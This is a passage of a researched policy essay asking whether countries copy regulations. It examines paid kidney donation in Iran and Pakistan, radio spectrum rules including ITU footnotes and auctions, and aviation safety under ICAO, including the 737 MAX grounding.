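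| Government | The operation and a year of medical cover for the seller | Varies |

Patients paid an average of about $4,400, less than two years' pay at the minimum wage. Inflation has reduced the government's reward from about $1,200 to $150. Sellers were typically married men of about 30 with eight years of schooling. Buyers were not usually rich either, since 47% were unemployed, and the foundation subsidizes poor patients. Practice differs between cities. In Shiraz, the authorities forbid payments above the official price, so buyers and sellers exchange the extra money secretly.

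Supporters of Iran's system of paid donation say it nearly eliminated the country's waiting list within about a decade. Moeindarbari and Feizi repeat this claim but also write that patients still wait months for a kidney, so the list is short at best. Critics say that paying donors slowed the growth of donation after death, which patients who need hearts or livers depend on. That criticism has weakened, because parliament approved donation after brain death in 2000 and more than half of transplants now come from dead donors.

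Reports conflict on how sellers fare after the operation. *A fair exchange*, which argues for compensating donors in England but not for copying Iran, cites a study of 60 Iranian donors in which 78% were satisfied and 22% had regrets. *Challenges and Opportunities in the Supply of Living Kidney Donation* cites reports that 60% of paid donors had poor health afterwards. In an earlier survey by the urologist Javad Zargooshi, 76% of sellers wanted Iran to ban the trade. Systematically following sellers for years after the operation would settle much of this, but Iran apparently does not do so.

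Iran has kept its system for nearly four decades despite the international norm. It may have had less standing to lose than other countries, because it was already isolated when the system began. The norm still seems to affect how Iranians describe the system. They call sellers "donors", and Moeindarbari and Feizi maintain that the system complies with the Declaration of Istanbul. That claim is hard to reconcile with the declaration's requirement that donors not gain financially.

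### Should the law allow payment?

Opponents of payment argue mainly that it exploits desperate people. A survey of sellers in Pakistan by Rizvi's hospital found that 69% were bonded labourers, who work to pay off a debt to their landlord. It also found that 93% of sellers had sold a kidney to repay debts and that 88% were no better off afterwards. Supporters reply that brokers cheated these people and that a regulated system could guarantee the price and the medical care. They add that a ban removes one of poor people's few options without reducing their poverty.

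Better regulation would not answer the whole objection. The philosopher Simon Rippon argues that even having the option to sell can harm poor people, because creditors can then demand that they use it. The Pakistani survey partly supports this, because so much of the money went towards debts. A government could reduce the danger by paying in a form that lenders can't easily seize, such as a pension or tax credits spread over several years.

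Another objection is that the rich would get the kidneys. Moeindarbari and Feizi propose that the government be the only buyer and allocate kidneys by medical need, as countries already do with organs from the dead. This is a good answer to unfair access, though poor people would still do most of the selling. It does not satisfy people who think putting a price on part of the body is wrong in itself. Supporters of payment point out that everyone else involved in a transplant, including the surgeon, already earns money from it.

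The case for payment rests on the shortage. Hunner, a blogger who supports rewarding donors, notes in *Let's end kidney deaths* (2025) that more than 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney and that surgeons transplant fewer than 30,000 a year. Moeindarbari and Feizi cite an estimate that paying each living donor $15,000 would end the American shortage. Transplants also save money because dialysis is expensive. Opponents reply that payment discourages people from donating for free, and very few people in Mashhad donate without payment. In Pakistan, unpaid donation grew after the ban. By Rizvi and colleagues' figures, transplants for Pakistanis fell only from about 1,000 a year to 871 in 2009, while those from unpaid donors rose from about 500 to perhaps 800 or more. But their hospital expanded free treatment at the same time, so the ban may not have caused the increase.

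Governments could learn from India and Pakistan that an unregulated organ trade harms sellers. Only Iran has tried a regulated trade nationally, and researchers disagree about the results, so its experience does not show that regulation fails. Learning from experience abroad therefore explains the bans better than it explains why almost no other country has tested a regulated trade.

### American proposals to reward donors

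Members of Congress have tried to allow such trials. A bill from Representatives Cartwright and Wilson, which the Cato Institute discussed in 2022, would have authorized government-run pilot studies of rewards for donors. The End Kidney Deaths Act, which its sponsors reintroduced in April 2025, would go further by giving people who donate a kidney to a stranger a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it.

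The Senate unanimously passed a more modest bill, the Living Donor Protection Act, in early December 2026, according to the PKD Foundation (2026), a charity for people with an inherited kidney disease. The bill, which still needs House approval, would protect donors' access to insurance and medical leave. EconoTimes' *GPO Record Lists No Senate Passage Action for Living Donor Bill* (2026) reports that the American Society of Transplant Surgeons had lobbied for it. The bill offers donors no reward, so it is compatible with the Declaration of Istanbul's rule of financial neutrality, which the $50,000 tax credit would break.

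## Do countries allocate radio spectrum in the same way?

Phones, televisions, aircraft radar and Wi-Fi routers all use radio waves, and the range of frequencies they can use is the radio spectrum. People feel far less strongly about radio frequencies than about kidneys, but governments almost everywhere control who may transmit on them. Hanson treats this control as a leading example of countries copying a bad American rule.

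His claim merges two decisions that a government makes about each band, or block of neighbouring frequencies. It decides what the band is for, such as television or mobile phones, and how people get to use it. Officials may choose who receives a licence, or sell the licence at auction. The law may also let anyone transmit without a licence, as with Wi-Fi, or let somebody own the band as property. Two countries could reserve the same band for mobile phones but hand out the licences differently.

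### Why neighbours coordinate

Suppose two neighbouring countries each run a radio station at 100 megahertz (MHz), with equal power. In open space, the strength of a signal falls with the square of the distance. A listener who lives 10 km from her own country's station and 30 km from the foreign one receives the home signal nine times as strongly:

(30 ÷ 10)² = 9

If a listener's radio needs the home signal to be 100 times stronger than the foreign one, and it is only nine times stronger, she will hear both stations at once. Her government could raise its station's power twelvefold, but that would spoil reception across the border. If the other government did the same, the home signal would again be only nine times stronger, and both would have larger electricity bills. Moving one station to 101 MHz costs less and solves the problem for everyone.

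Governments have a reason to agree on radio frequencies even if their officials don't care what foreigners think of them, because a government that breaks the agreement harms its own listeners too.

Preventing interference is a weaker reason to match the rules of distant countries, since a router in London can't disrupt anyone's signal in Peru. Satellites, ships and aircraft do need matching rules over large areas. For phones and routers, the main benefit of matching a distant country's rules is cheaper equipment, because manufacturers can sell the same model in both places.

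### How the International Telecommunication Union works

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, maintains the Radio Regulations, a treaty with a table of the services that may use each band. A government can still license a station that departs from the table, as long as the station doesn't cause harmful interference to foreign stations that follow it and doesn't claim protection from them. The treaty mostly restricts what countries do to each other. But *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27* (Kane and Scherer, 2026) points out that many countries copy ITU rules directly into their domestic law.

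The table divides the world into three regions. Region 1 is Europe, Africa, the former Soviet Union and most of the Middle East. Region 2 is the Americas, and Region 3 is the rest of Asia and the Pacific. Uses have often differed between regions. In the 1990s European mobile networks used bands around 900 and 1,800 MHz, while American ones used 850 and 1,900. As a result, many travellers' phones did not work on the other side of the Atlantic.

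Governments revise the treaty at conferences every three to four years. The 2023 conference in Dubai attracted over 3,900 delegates from 163 countries, according to Watson's *WRC-23 dossier updated with outcomes*. Few other fields bring so many of the world's regulators together for four weeks at a time. If contact among officials were enough to produce conformity, it should be clear in how countries allocate spectrum.

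The conference gives countries several ways to differ. One is a reservation, in which a government declares that it may not apply a provision. Under the conference's final acts (ITU, 2024), other members then need not observe that provision in their dealings with that government. This penalty, the loss of a specific legal protection, applies whether or not anyone disapproves.

Countries can also join or leave a footnote in the table by adding or removing their names. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union's summary, *WRC 23 outcome for Mobile service and IMT* (2024), lists one band that only 15 countries in the Americas opened to mobile networks and another that only 12 opened. One footnote on mobile networks came with strict power limits to protect ships and aircraft in international waters and airspace. According to Rathod, some coastal African countries withdrew from it because of these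 limits, while several other countries joined.

### Did the world copy Herbert Hoover?

Hanson's source in the Overcoming Bias post is Thomas Hazlett, whose evidence concerns what happened inside the United States in 1926 and 1927.

Under a 1912 law, the US secretary of commerce licensed radio stations. Herbert Hoover held the office when broadcasting grew rapidly in the early 1920s. He generally respected the claim of whoever had used a frequency first, and people bought and sold stations together with their frequencies. In 1926 a federal court ruled that he had no power to confine a station to its assigned frequency. Hoover did not appeal, and he stopped enforcing frequency assignments. Within months about 200 new stations had started up and others had moved to better frequencies, so listeners often heard several stations at once.

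An Illinois court then protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station from a newcomer that had moved too close to its frequency, because the *Tribune* had been there first. A month later, in December 1926, Congress required broadcasters to sign away any claim to own their frequencies. The Radio Act of 1927 created a federal commission to license stations in the public interest. Hazlett infers that politicians wanted influence over broadcasters, that established stations wanted protection from competitors, and that licensing suited both better than the property rights that courts had begun to recognize.

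The court case and the timing of Congress's response are good evidence that property rights were a real possibility in America. Hoover's motives are harder to establish. For years he had asked Congress for stronger powers, which fits both a plan to gain control and a sincere belief that the law was inadequate.

The dates contradict the claim that other countries copied him. Britain passed its Wireless Telegraphy Act in 1904, before broadcasting existed. Even experimenters needed a licence from the Post Office, according to the Science Museum Group's description of one it owns, *Experimental Form 1 (Licence to use Wireless Telegraph), 1905*. The law extended a Post Office monopoly that dated from 1869. Hansard (1904), the record of parliamentary debates, shows the House of Commons exempting some stations from fees if they sent only telegrams outside this "exclusive privilege". Australia required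 licences from 1905.

American law may have followed foreign practice. In 1912 the United States ratified an international wireless convention that obliged governments to license stations on ships, and it passed its own licensing law the same year. Many European governments then went further than the United States ever did by giving all broadcasting to a public monopoly such as the BBC.

Governments that already ran the telegraph had their own reasons to control wireless, including revenue and naval security, so licensing could become common without anyone imitating Hoover. Hanson could still argue that other countries would have copied private ownership if American courts had been allowed to develop it. This is possible, because other governments did copy a market method after the United States adopted it.

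### From Coase's proposal to auctions

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the scarcity of radio frequencies was no reason for officials to choose who gets them, since land is also scarce and people buy and sell it. He proposed that the government define rights to frequencies, sell them, and let the owners trade them. A commissioner at the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, asked him whether the proposal was a joke when he presented it there.

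In 1989, thirty years after the idea was proposed, New Zealand became the first country to create tradable spectrum rights. The rights lasted up to 20 years, and the government began selling them by tender. The highest bidder paid only the second-highest bid, so one firm that had offered NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6. The United States had first assigned licences through hearings, known as beauty contests, at which applicants competed to seem most deserving. It then tried lotteries, and one group that won the mobile licence for Cape Cod sold it for about $41 million. Despite New Zealand's embarrassing results, Congress authorized auctions in 1993, and the first took place in 1994.

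Auctions then spread widely. *Auction design and auction outcomes* (Koutroumpis and Cave, 2018) covers 371 auctions in 85 countries between 1994 and 2015, or about 17 a year, including regional auctions within countries. Auctions have since become somewhat less common. *Beauty contests assignments tie with auctions in Q2 2021* (Youell, 2021) reports that six countries completed auctions in that quarter and six held beauty contests. *Spectrum Auctions* (2026), by GSA, a trade association of mobile equipment suppliers, reports 11 auctions for 5G networks in the year to April 2026 and 13 countries planning more. The three counts cover different things, so they can't show a precise trend.

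Revenue is the most obvious reason for the spread of auctions. Koutroumpis and Cave found that every auction design brought in more money than beauty contests or other administrative awards, after adjusting for population and the amount of spectrum. Finance ministers could already see the potential revenue in 2000, when Britain's auction of third-generation (3G) mobile licences raised £22.5 billion in April and Germany's raised about €50 billion in August. But Switzerland's auction a few months later had only as many bidders as licences and earned very little.

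Governments also learned what goes wrong when officials or chance decide who gets spectrum. Youell writes in *The rise and fall of spectrum auctions* that a consensus for auctions grew in the 1990s and 2000s after high-profile failures of beauty contests and lotteries. It is less clear whether phone users gained. Some economists blame high bids for leaving companies in debt and slowing the construction of networks, while others reply that a company has the same reason to build no matter how much it paid for its licence.

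Fashion may have helped auctions spread, since regulators shared advice as well as results. European administrations hired outside consultants for auctions and beauty contests between 1990 and 2004, according to a report by CEPT, the association of European postal and telecommunications authorities. A consultant who has run one country's auction has an interest in recommending another. But several governments held out, which suggests that governments weren't merely following fashion. Norway and Sweden awarded their 3G licences by beauty contest in late 2000, after Britain and Germany had raised billions from auctions. China still doesn't auction mobile frequencies, according to CMS's *5G regulation and law in China*. In 2018 France waived the fees for renewing some licences in return for better coverage, according to DRI.

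Most auctions also left out a large part of Coase's proposal, because the buyer of a mobile licence gets a band that the government has already reserved for mobile use. Guatemala went further with its 1996 telecommunications law, which lets anyone request an unused band. The regulator holds an auction if others want it too. The winner receives a renewable 15-year title, can divide, lease or sell it, and chooses how to use the band within limits on power and interference. El Salvador passed a similar law a year later.

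Hazlett and Giancarlo Ibárgüen, who had promoted Guatemala's reform, studied both reforms and reported favourable results for mobile competition and prices. Few countries followed. An ordinary auction raises money for the state without giving up its control over how companies use the spectrum, so governments had a reason to copy auctions but not Guatemala's reform, even if nobody would have blamed them for copying both. Guatemala also lacked the influence of the United States, so it is hard to say whether other governments rejected its results or never looked at them.

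### The 6 gigahertz split

The 6 gigahertz (GHz) band, which runs from 5,925 to 7,125 MHz, is suitable for both Wi-Fi and mobile networks. The largest economies have recently made different choices about how to use it.

| | Lower part (to 6,425 MHz) | Upper part (from 6,425 MHz) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Wi-Fi, without a licence | Wi-Fi, without a licence |
| European Union | Wi-Fi, without a licence | Advisers recommend priority for mobile from 6,585 MHz; the rest is undecided |
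| Britain | Wi-Fi, without a licence | Wi-Fi has priority to 6,585 MHz and mobile above it |
| China | A private 5G network has a licence for 200 MHz | Mobile |

China reserved the upper part of the 6 GHz band for mobile networks in 2023, a few months before the Dubai conference. Mobile World Live reported that China said it was the first country to do so and hoped to promote a global or regional division of the spectrum. Other Asian governments had already split over the band. South Korea followed the United States and Japan followed Europe, according to ABI Research's *China's First Non-Telco Private 5G License Includes Coveted 6 GHz Spectrum* (2022).

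The conference accommodated nearly everyone. Its main footnote, which the Irish regulator ComReg reproduces in *5.457E in the Radio Frequency Table Allocation of Ireland*, identifies the whole upper part for mobile networks in Region 1 and the top 100 MHz in Region 3. The identification is for governments "wishing to implement" such networks. It gives mobile no priority, and the footnote also mentions Wi-Fi. A second footnote covers Brazil and Mexico, and a third covers Cambodia, Laos and the Maldives. China acted at home without a footnote covering the rest of the upper part.

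A footnote can still influence governments it doesn't bind. PolicyTracker, a spectrum research firm, says that identifying a band for mobile often encourages regulators to auction it. It adds that Wi-Fi companies at first lobbied national regulators and avoided the ITU, until the 2019 conference put the band on the agenda for the 2023 conference.

Britain's decision shows what a regulator weighs when deciding whether to depart from its neighbours. Ofcom's *Expanding access to the 6 GHz band for commercial mobile and Wi-Fi* (2026) explains why Britain did not wait for a European decision, which Ofcom expects in late 2027 or 2028. Mobile operators, along with Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm, had warned that equipment would cost more if Britain diverged, while Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel and Meta urged Ofcom to go ahead. One operator warned that British Wi-Fi could interfere with mobile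 networks abroad. Ofcom judged this risk negligible for low-power indoor routers, and it will use a database to control which channels stronger or outdoor devices may use.

Ofcom's technical case for Wi-Fi centred on the 160 MHz between 6,425 and 6,585 MHz. The 500 MHz already open to Wi-Fi fits six 80 MHz channels (500 ÷ 80 = 6.25), and adding 160 MHz makes room for eight. Offices and blocks of flats often need eight so that nearby routers don't interfere with one another. Giving the 160 MHz to mobile operators instead would have increased their low and mid-frequency spectrum by just under 10%.

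Standing hardly figures in this reasoning. Ofcom even hoped that acting early would influence the European decision. It did follow Europe's expected plan for the other 540 MHz, mainly so that British networks could use the same equipment. Even a regulator that is free to differ will often conform if differing makes equipment more expensive, whether or not it fears blame.

National officials in the European Union want to keep similar freedom. The Radio Spectrum Policy Group, which recommended the mobile priority, also opposes transferring many national spectrum powers to the EU, according to Telecompaper's *EU radio spectrum advisor questions proposed licensing reforms*.

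By late 2026, other countries could see results from the American choice. Bubley (2026), in *New research shows 6GHz Wi-Fi is growing fast*, reports accelerating use in the United States and slower growth in Europe, which he attributes to restricted spectrum and uneven upgrades of home equipment. Mobile use of the band had barely begun anywhere. ABI Research's *China Approves 6 GHz Trial Spectrum for 6G Development* (2026) reports that China authorized field trials of 6G, the next generation of mobile technology, only in May 2026. Governments that reserve the band for mobile are therefore relying on forecasts of demand. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, says countries with more than 80% of the world's population support mobile use of the upper part. China's choice counts heavily in that figure because of its large population, and some countries that support mobile use, such as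 Britain, also allow Wi-Fi.

The next conference meets in Shanghai in October and November 2027. Ericsson expects China, Indonesia, Vietnam and several other Asian countries to join the footnote that now lists Cambodia, Laos and the Maldives. Kane and Scherer, who work at an American think tank, want the United States to defend Wi-Fi's use of the whole band. European authorities plan to finish their technical reports on the disputed 160 MHz in March 2028. If they assign it to mobile networks, British routers will use the same frequencies as phone networks across the Channel.

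## How uniform are aviation safety rules?

An airliner that takes off from Lagos under Nigerian rules may land in London six hours later, so British officials must either inspect it thoroughly themselves or trust the Nigerians who did. Governments decided to rely mostly on trust, and in 1944 they agreed by treaty on what each must do to deserve it. This is enough to explain why aviation safety rules are so similar on paper, though enforcement varies much more.

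### How a standard becomes national law

Fifty-two countries signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago in December 1944. The Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 members. A council of 36 members adopts safety standards by a two-thirds majority and publishes them in annexes to the Convention. A country whose rules differ from a standard must notify ICAO of the difference. If a country meets the minimum standards, the other members must recognize the pilot licences and aircraft certificates it issues.

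Until 2006, the international standard barred anyone over 60 from captaining an international airline flight. In March of that year, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization raised the limit to 65 from November, provided the other pilot was under 60. The United States kept its own limit of 60, set in 1959, but had to admit foreign airlines whose captains met the new standard. A 62-year-old could therefore captain a British airliner into New York but not an American one.

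American pilots complained, and in January 2007 the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, promised to propose adopting the international limit. She said foreign airlines had shown that older pilots could fly safely. Congress raised the American limit that December. The law required a younger second pilot on international flights only while ICAO did, so that requirement ended when ICAO dropped its own in 2014.

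In this case the world relaxed a rule and the United States followed. The officials may have learned from experience abroad, as they said, but the treaty had also put American pilots at a disadvantage that Congress could easily remove. MacKerron's ratchet can't explain the change, because it pushes only towards stricter rules.

### Common rules, uneven oversight

ICAO has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999. Its auditors work from a list of several hundred questions, such as whether a country has enough trained inspectors, and calculate a score:

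score = satisfactory answers ÷ questions that apply to the country × 100

If 700 questions apply to a country and auditors are satisfied on 490, the country scores 70%. The score measures what its national authority does, so a country can score badly even if its airlines are safe.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives audit results by region. It scores eight elements, including whether a country has an adequate aviation law and whether its aviation authority gets known safety problems fixed.

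| Region | Aviation law, 2014 | Aviation law, 2024 | Fixing problems, 2014 | Fixing problems, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 78.9% | 84.5% | 69.3% | 70.5% |
| Middle East | 74.9% | 83.7% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| Western and Central Africa | 67.9% | 82.6% | 28.5% | 35.7% |
| South America | 80.5% | 78.3% | 65.1% | 63.9% |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 80.1% | 74.5% | 64.0% | 56.6% |
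| Eastern and Southern Africa | 58.8% | 73.5% | 24.0% | 37.6% |
| Asia and Pacific | 69.7% | 69.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

In 2024, the highest- and lowest-scoring regions were about 15 points apart on their aviation safety laws but 35 points apart on fixing problems that inspectors find. Western and Central Africa scored nearly the same as Europe on laws but about half as high on fixing problems. Both gaps have narrowed since 2014, when they were about 22 and 45 points, so the regions are converging, though proportionally more slowly in practice than in law.

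The global figures show the same imbalance. Over the decade, average scores for laws, institutions, staff and guidance rose by 9.6 points, while those for licensing, inspection and fixing problems rose by about 3.7. Parliament can pass a law in one vote, but an authority has to pay its inspectors every year, and airlines may offer them better salaries.

Regional averages also hide large differences between neighbours. South Africa had a preliminary score of 95.12% in April 2026, according to Nagiah, Geldenhuys and Laher. Nigeria reached 91.45% the same month, up from 70.12% in 2023, Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports. But when ICAO compared countries' latest audits with their previous ones, it found that scores had risen in 50 cases, by 21 points on average, and fallen in 39, by 15.

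According to ICAO, the worldwide average score in its safety audits reached 69% in 2025. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that auditors recorded 2,862 new deficiencies that year and closed 985. They also had to postpone seven visits. At the end of 2024, they had never audited six ICAO members, including Somalia and Yemen.

### Penalties from powerful markets

ICAO can embarrass a country by publishing its results, but it can't stop that country's planes from flying. The United States and the European Union can restrict foreign airlines' flights to their own territory. In 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, the FAA began rating foreign aviation authorities. If it puts a country in Category 2, that country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add any, and American airlines can't sell seats on those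 flights under their own flight numbers. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. It sometimes bans every airline that a country has certified, as it did with Indonesia's in 2007, and it lifted the last of the Indonesian bans in 2018.

The FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, which kept Mexican airlines from expanding in their most important foreign market. Mexico amended its aviation law, and the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. The commercial harm gave Mexican legislators a reason to act even if they didn't care what foreign regulators thought of them. A country whose airlines never fly to America or Europe has much less to fear from either penalty, though disapproval from peers could still influence its officials.

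Countries with smaller markets can impose penalties too. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights in 2015, after ICAO's auditors found serious faults in Thailand's oversight. The FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating later that year and didn't restore it until April 2025.

The FAA judges foreign authorities by ICAO's minimum standards, not by its own stricter rules. The two largest markets are therefore enforcing a treaty that the penalized countries have also signed. The safety benefit is hard to measure because the countries that attract penalties have weak oversight, and so have the most room to improve even without them.

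### The grounding of the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. Regulators had to decide what to do before investigators found that in both cases a faulty sensor had led an automatic system, MCAS, to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

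| Greenwich time | Hours after the second crash | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 10:00 | 28 | China's deadline for its airlines to stop flying the MAX |
| 12 March, 06:00 | 48 | Singapore's suspension takes effect |
| 12 March, by 14:18 | Under 57 | Britain has halted flights, and Europe is preparing to follow |
| 12 March, 19:00 | 61 | The European Union's suspension takes effect |
| 12 March, evening in Washington | About 64 | The FAA repeats that it has no basis for grounding the aircraft |
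| 13 March, around midday in Ottawa | About 83 | Canada grounds it |
| 13 March, afternoon in Washington | About 85 | The United States grounds it |

Indonesia acted about nine hours after China. Katz, Jasper and Pérez (2019) reported Europe's plans on the afternoon of 12 March in *Europe Preparing to Ground Boeing 737 Max After U.K. Halts Flights*. If European countries are counted separately from the European Union, two authorities issued orders on 11 March, 25 on 12 March and 37 on 13 March.

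None of these regulators had data from the flight recorders, which did not reach the French laboratory that read them until 14 March. But everyone knew that two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off within five months. Flight Safety Foundation's *EASA Suspends 737 MAX Operations* (2019) notes that more than one regulator mentioned the Indonesian crash in explaining its order. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also linked the crashes, writing in its directive to foreign airlines, *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), that it could not exclude similar causes.

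Public figures were enough to make coincidence look unlikely. The worldwide MAX fleet was making about 8,600 flights a week in March 2019. Suppose it had flown that often throughout the 19 weeks between the crashes, which overstates its flying because the fleet was still growing. By ICAO's count, airliners had 0.27 fatal accidents per million flights in 2024. At that rate, the expected number of fatal MAX accidents in those weeks would be:

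8,600 × 19 × 0.27 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.04

So there was only about a 4% chance of a second fatal crash if the MAX was as safe as other airliners. A cautious regulator could reasonably ground the aircraft on that basis without knowing what was wrong with it.

The FAA had better information than any of the regulators that acted before it. In November 2018, soon after the first crash, it told pilots how to respond to the fault. The next month, its staff reviewed an internal analysis which estimated that the fault, if uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime. After the second crash, engineers in its Seattle office recommended grounding the aircraft, according to Associated Press' *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023). One engineer made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what the agency's guidelines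 allow. Senior officials preferred to wait for detailed data. A government inspector later concluded that waiting was consistent with the FAA's usual procedures but that the procedures were "outdated" (CNN, 2023). The FAA acted late because it demanded more proof, and possibly because it was reluctant to act against a major American manufacturer.

### Copying, caution or shared evidence?

Caution explains the early grounding orders best, since China had no other government's order to copy. China's motives may have been mixed. FlightGlobal observed that people could at first attribute its order to politics, and a Washington Post report, carried by the South China Morning Post as *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge*, described the order as a challenge to the FAA's authority. But political motives don't explain why Singapore and Britain, both on good terms with Washington,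 acted a day later.

Some later orders look more like copying or fear of blame. According to Fortune (2019), Thailand said on 11 March that it had no plans to ground the aircraft. It grounded them on 13 March, before the Americans announced any new evidence. The main change in those two days was that 27 other authorities had acted. If a Thai MAX had then crashed, Thai officials would have had to explain why they alone had thought it safe. They may also have treated the other decisions as evidence that something was wrong, a pattern economists call a cascade. Of the 37 authorities that acted on 13 March, only five had an airline of their own flying the MAX, so most could protect themselves from blame without disrupting their own airlines.

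Canada and the United States cited shared evidence for grounding the 737 MAX. Travelweek's *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max* recounts that Canada's transport minister had said he would happily fly on a MAX, then reversed himself because of new data. The data were satellite records showing that the Ethiopian aircraft had moved much like the Indonesian one. The FAA also cited wreckage showing the aircraft's configuration just after take-off. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) adds that President Trump called for the grounding before the agency ordered it. The FAA faced new evidence, presidential pressure and near-total isolation within about a day, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered most.

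Hanson's argument about blame therefore fits part of the sequence, particularly the rush on the second and third days. But regulators were not deferring to the most prestigious regulator among them. They normally follow the authority in the country that designed an aircraft, but EASA's *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019) lists no foreign directive as its basis. They reached a consensus in two days, against the FAA's public advice. They were also agreeing on a temporary precaution, which is easier to agree on than a permanent change in the law.

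The FAA moved faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Portland, Oregon. The agency says it grounded the model "within hours", and EASA adopted the American requirements soon afterwards. The FAA may have learned from its slower response in 2019, or its officials may have wanted to avoid the same criticism.

### The aircraft's return

Regulators had grounded the MAX within days of one another, but they let it return over a period of more than a year.

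| Authority | Approval | Days after the US | Conditions or delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 November 2020 | 0 | New software, changes to wiring, and simulator training for pilots |
| Canada | 18 January 2021 | 61 | Pilots must also have a way to silence a false stall warning |
| European Union | 27 January 2021 | 70 | Similar to Canada's, with a temporary ban on some precision landings |
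| China | 2 December 2021 | 379 | Airlines had to modify aircraft and train pilots; passenger flights resumed in January 2023 |

Before the 737 MAX crashes, EASA and the FAA had accepted much of each other's work on new aircraft. This saved effort, but it meant that a mistake in the American approval could go unchecked in Europe. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that the FAA had not understood MCAS, the MAX's automated flight-control software, well enough when it approved the aircraft. EASA then examined the MAX's flight controls itself, and has since looked more closely at other American designs.

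It also pressed Boeing for a third source of data on the angle of the aircraft's nose to the airflow, since MCAS had relied on a single sensor. Boeing agreed to develop one. In December 2022 Congress required airlines to fit every MAX with both this improvement and the means of silencing false warnings. Foreign conditions became American law because Boeing's customers operate across borders and the two authorities had technical reasons for their demands.

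China's longer delay is harder to interpret. Its regulator had asked for design changes and clear findings about the crashes, but relations with the United States were also poor, so outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or politics held up the approval.

### American rules that others didn't copy

Hanson's puzzle began with J. Storrs Hall's complaint that regulation had held back aviation. If the world copies excessive American rules, the oddest ones should have spread, but one of the best known has not. In February 2009 a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The victims' families campaigned for tougher rules, and since 2013 American airlines have generally had to hire first officers with at least 1,500 hours of flying experience, up from 250, although both pilots in the crash had more than 1,500. Military pilots and graduates of approved courses need fewer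 hours.

European airlines still hire first officers with a few hundred hours or less, after intensive training in simulators. ICAO created a licence for this kind of training in 2006 and kept it after the United States adopted its 1,500-hour rule. The rule's history matches what the reader of Hanson's post said about accidents and bereaved families, but the pressure did not extend beyond the United States. Foreign airlines have good reason to oppose a rule that would make pilots scarcer and more expensive.

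Accident rates don't clearly show that its extra rules make the United States safer. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 1.32 accidents per million flights worldwide in 2025. North America had 1.68, and its five-year average of 1.33 was also slightly above the world's 1.27, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. These figures include minor accidents, such as damage on the ground. Fatal accidents matter more to passengers, but they are too rare to compare countries reliably. For nearly 16 years after the Buffalo crash, no American airliner crash killed everyone on board. Supporters credit the 1,500-hour rule, though training and rest requirements also changed in that period. The period ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people.

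Africa's rate was 7.86, according to Observer24's *Africa leads global aviation accident rates in 2025*. That figure reflects only seven accidents, so one more would have raised it by over a point. But Africa's five-year average was even higher, at 9.37, and its authorities score lowest for fixing known problems. Enforcing the common standards better would probably save more lives than matching the strictest American rules.

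Supersonic flight is a better example for Hanson. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, because sonic booms disturbed people and could break windows. Several European countries restricted such flights at about the same time. They may have influenced one another, but sonic booms cause the same problems everywhere, so each country could have reached its decision independently.

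The American ban could also hold back supersonic travel even if no other country copied it. A manufacturer has to spread enormous development costs over many sales, and routes across the United States are among the most valuable for a supersonic plane. Without them, permission from a smaller country won't make the project profitable. Concorde flew to New York for more than 25 years, but it could fly at full speed only over the ocean, and its builders sold it only to the British and French national airlines. This answers much of Hanson's question about why no rival country took up the technology.

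In early 2025 the American company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on civil supersonic flight over land and replace it with a noise standard. His order also told officials to seek agreement with ICAO and foreign regulators, since a supersonic airliner allowed to fly over the United States would still need permission to land in other countries. Other governments will be learning from the tests if they study them and then set noise limits, but if they keep their bans, the reason is as likely to be voters who dislike noise as fear of breaking with other countries.

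### Certification becomes a trade dispute

Governments have begun to use aircraft approvals openly in trade disputes. In January 2026 Trump threatened to withdraw American certification from Canadian-built aircraft, accusing Canada of refusing to certify several business jets from the American company Gulfstream. Canada's regulator and the FAA had long relied on each other's assessments. That arrangement depends on both sides believing that a refusal is about safety, which is harder once a president bargains with approvals.

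China's regulator certified the C919, a competitor to the 737, in 2022, and China wants foreign regulators to approve it too. In April 2025 EASA's director said the agency would need another three to six years to certify it. Chinese airlines can fly it at home in the meantime. Vietnam changed its rules in 2025 to accept aircraft with Chinese certification, and Vietnamese passengers have since flown on a smaller Chinese jet. If more of China's neighbours do the same, a manufacturer could sell airliners across much of Asia without approval from either the FAA or EASA.

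## How could social pressure make regulators conform?

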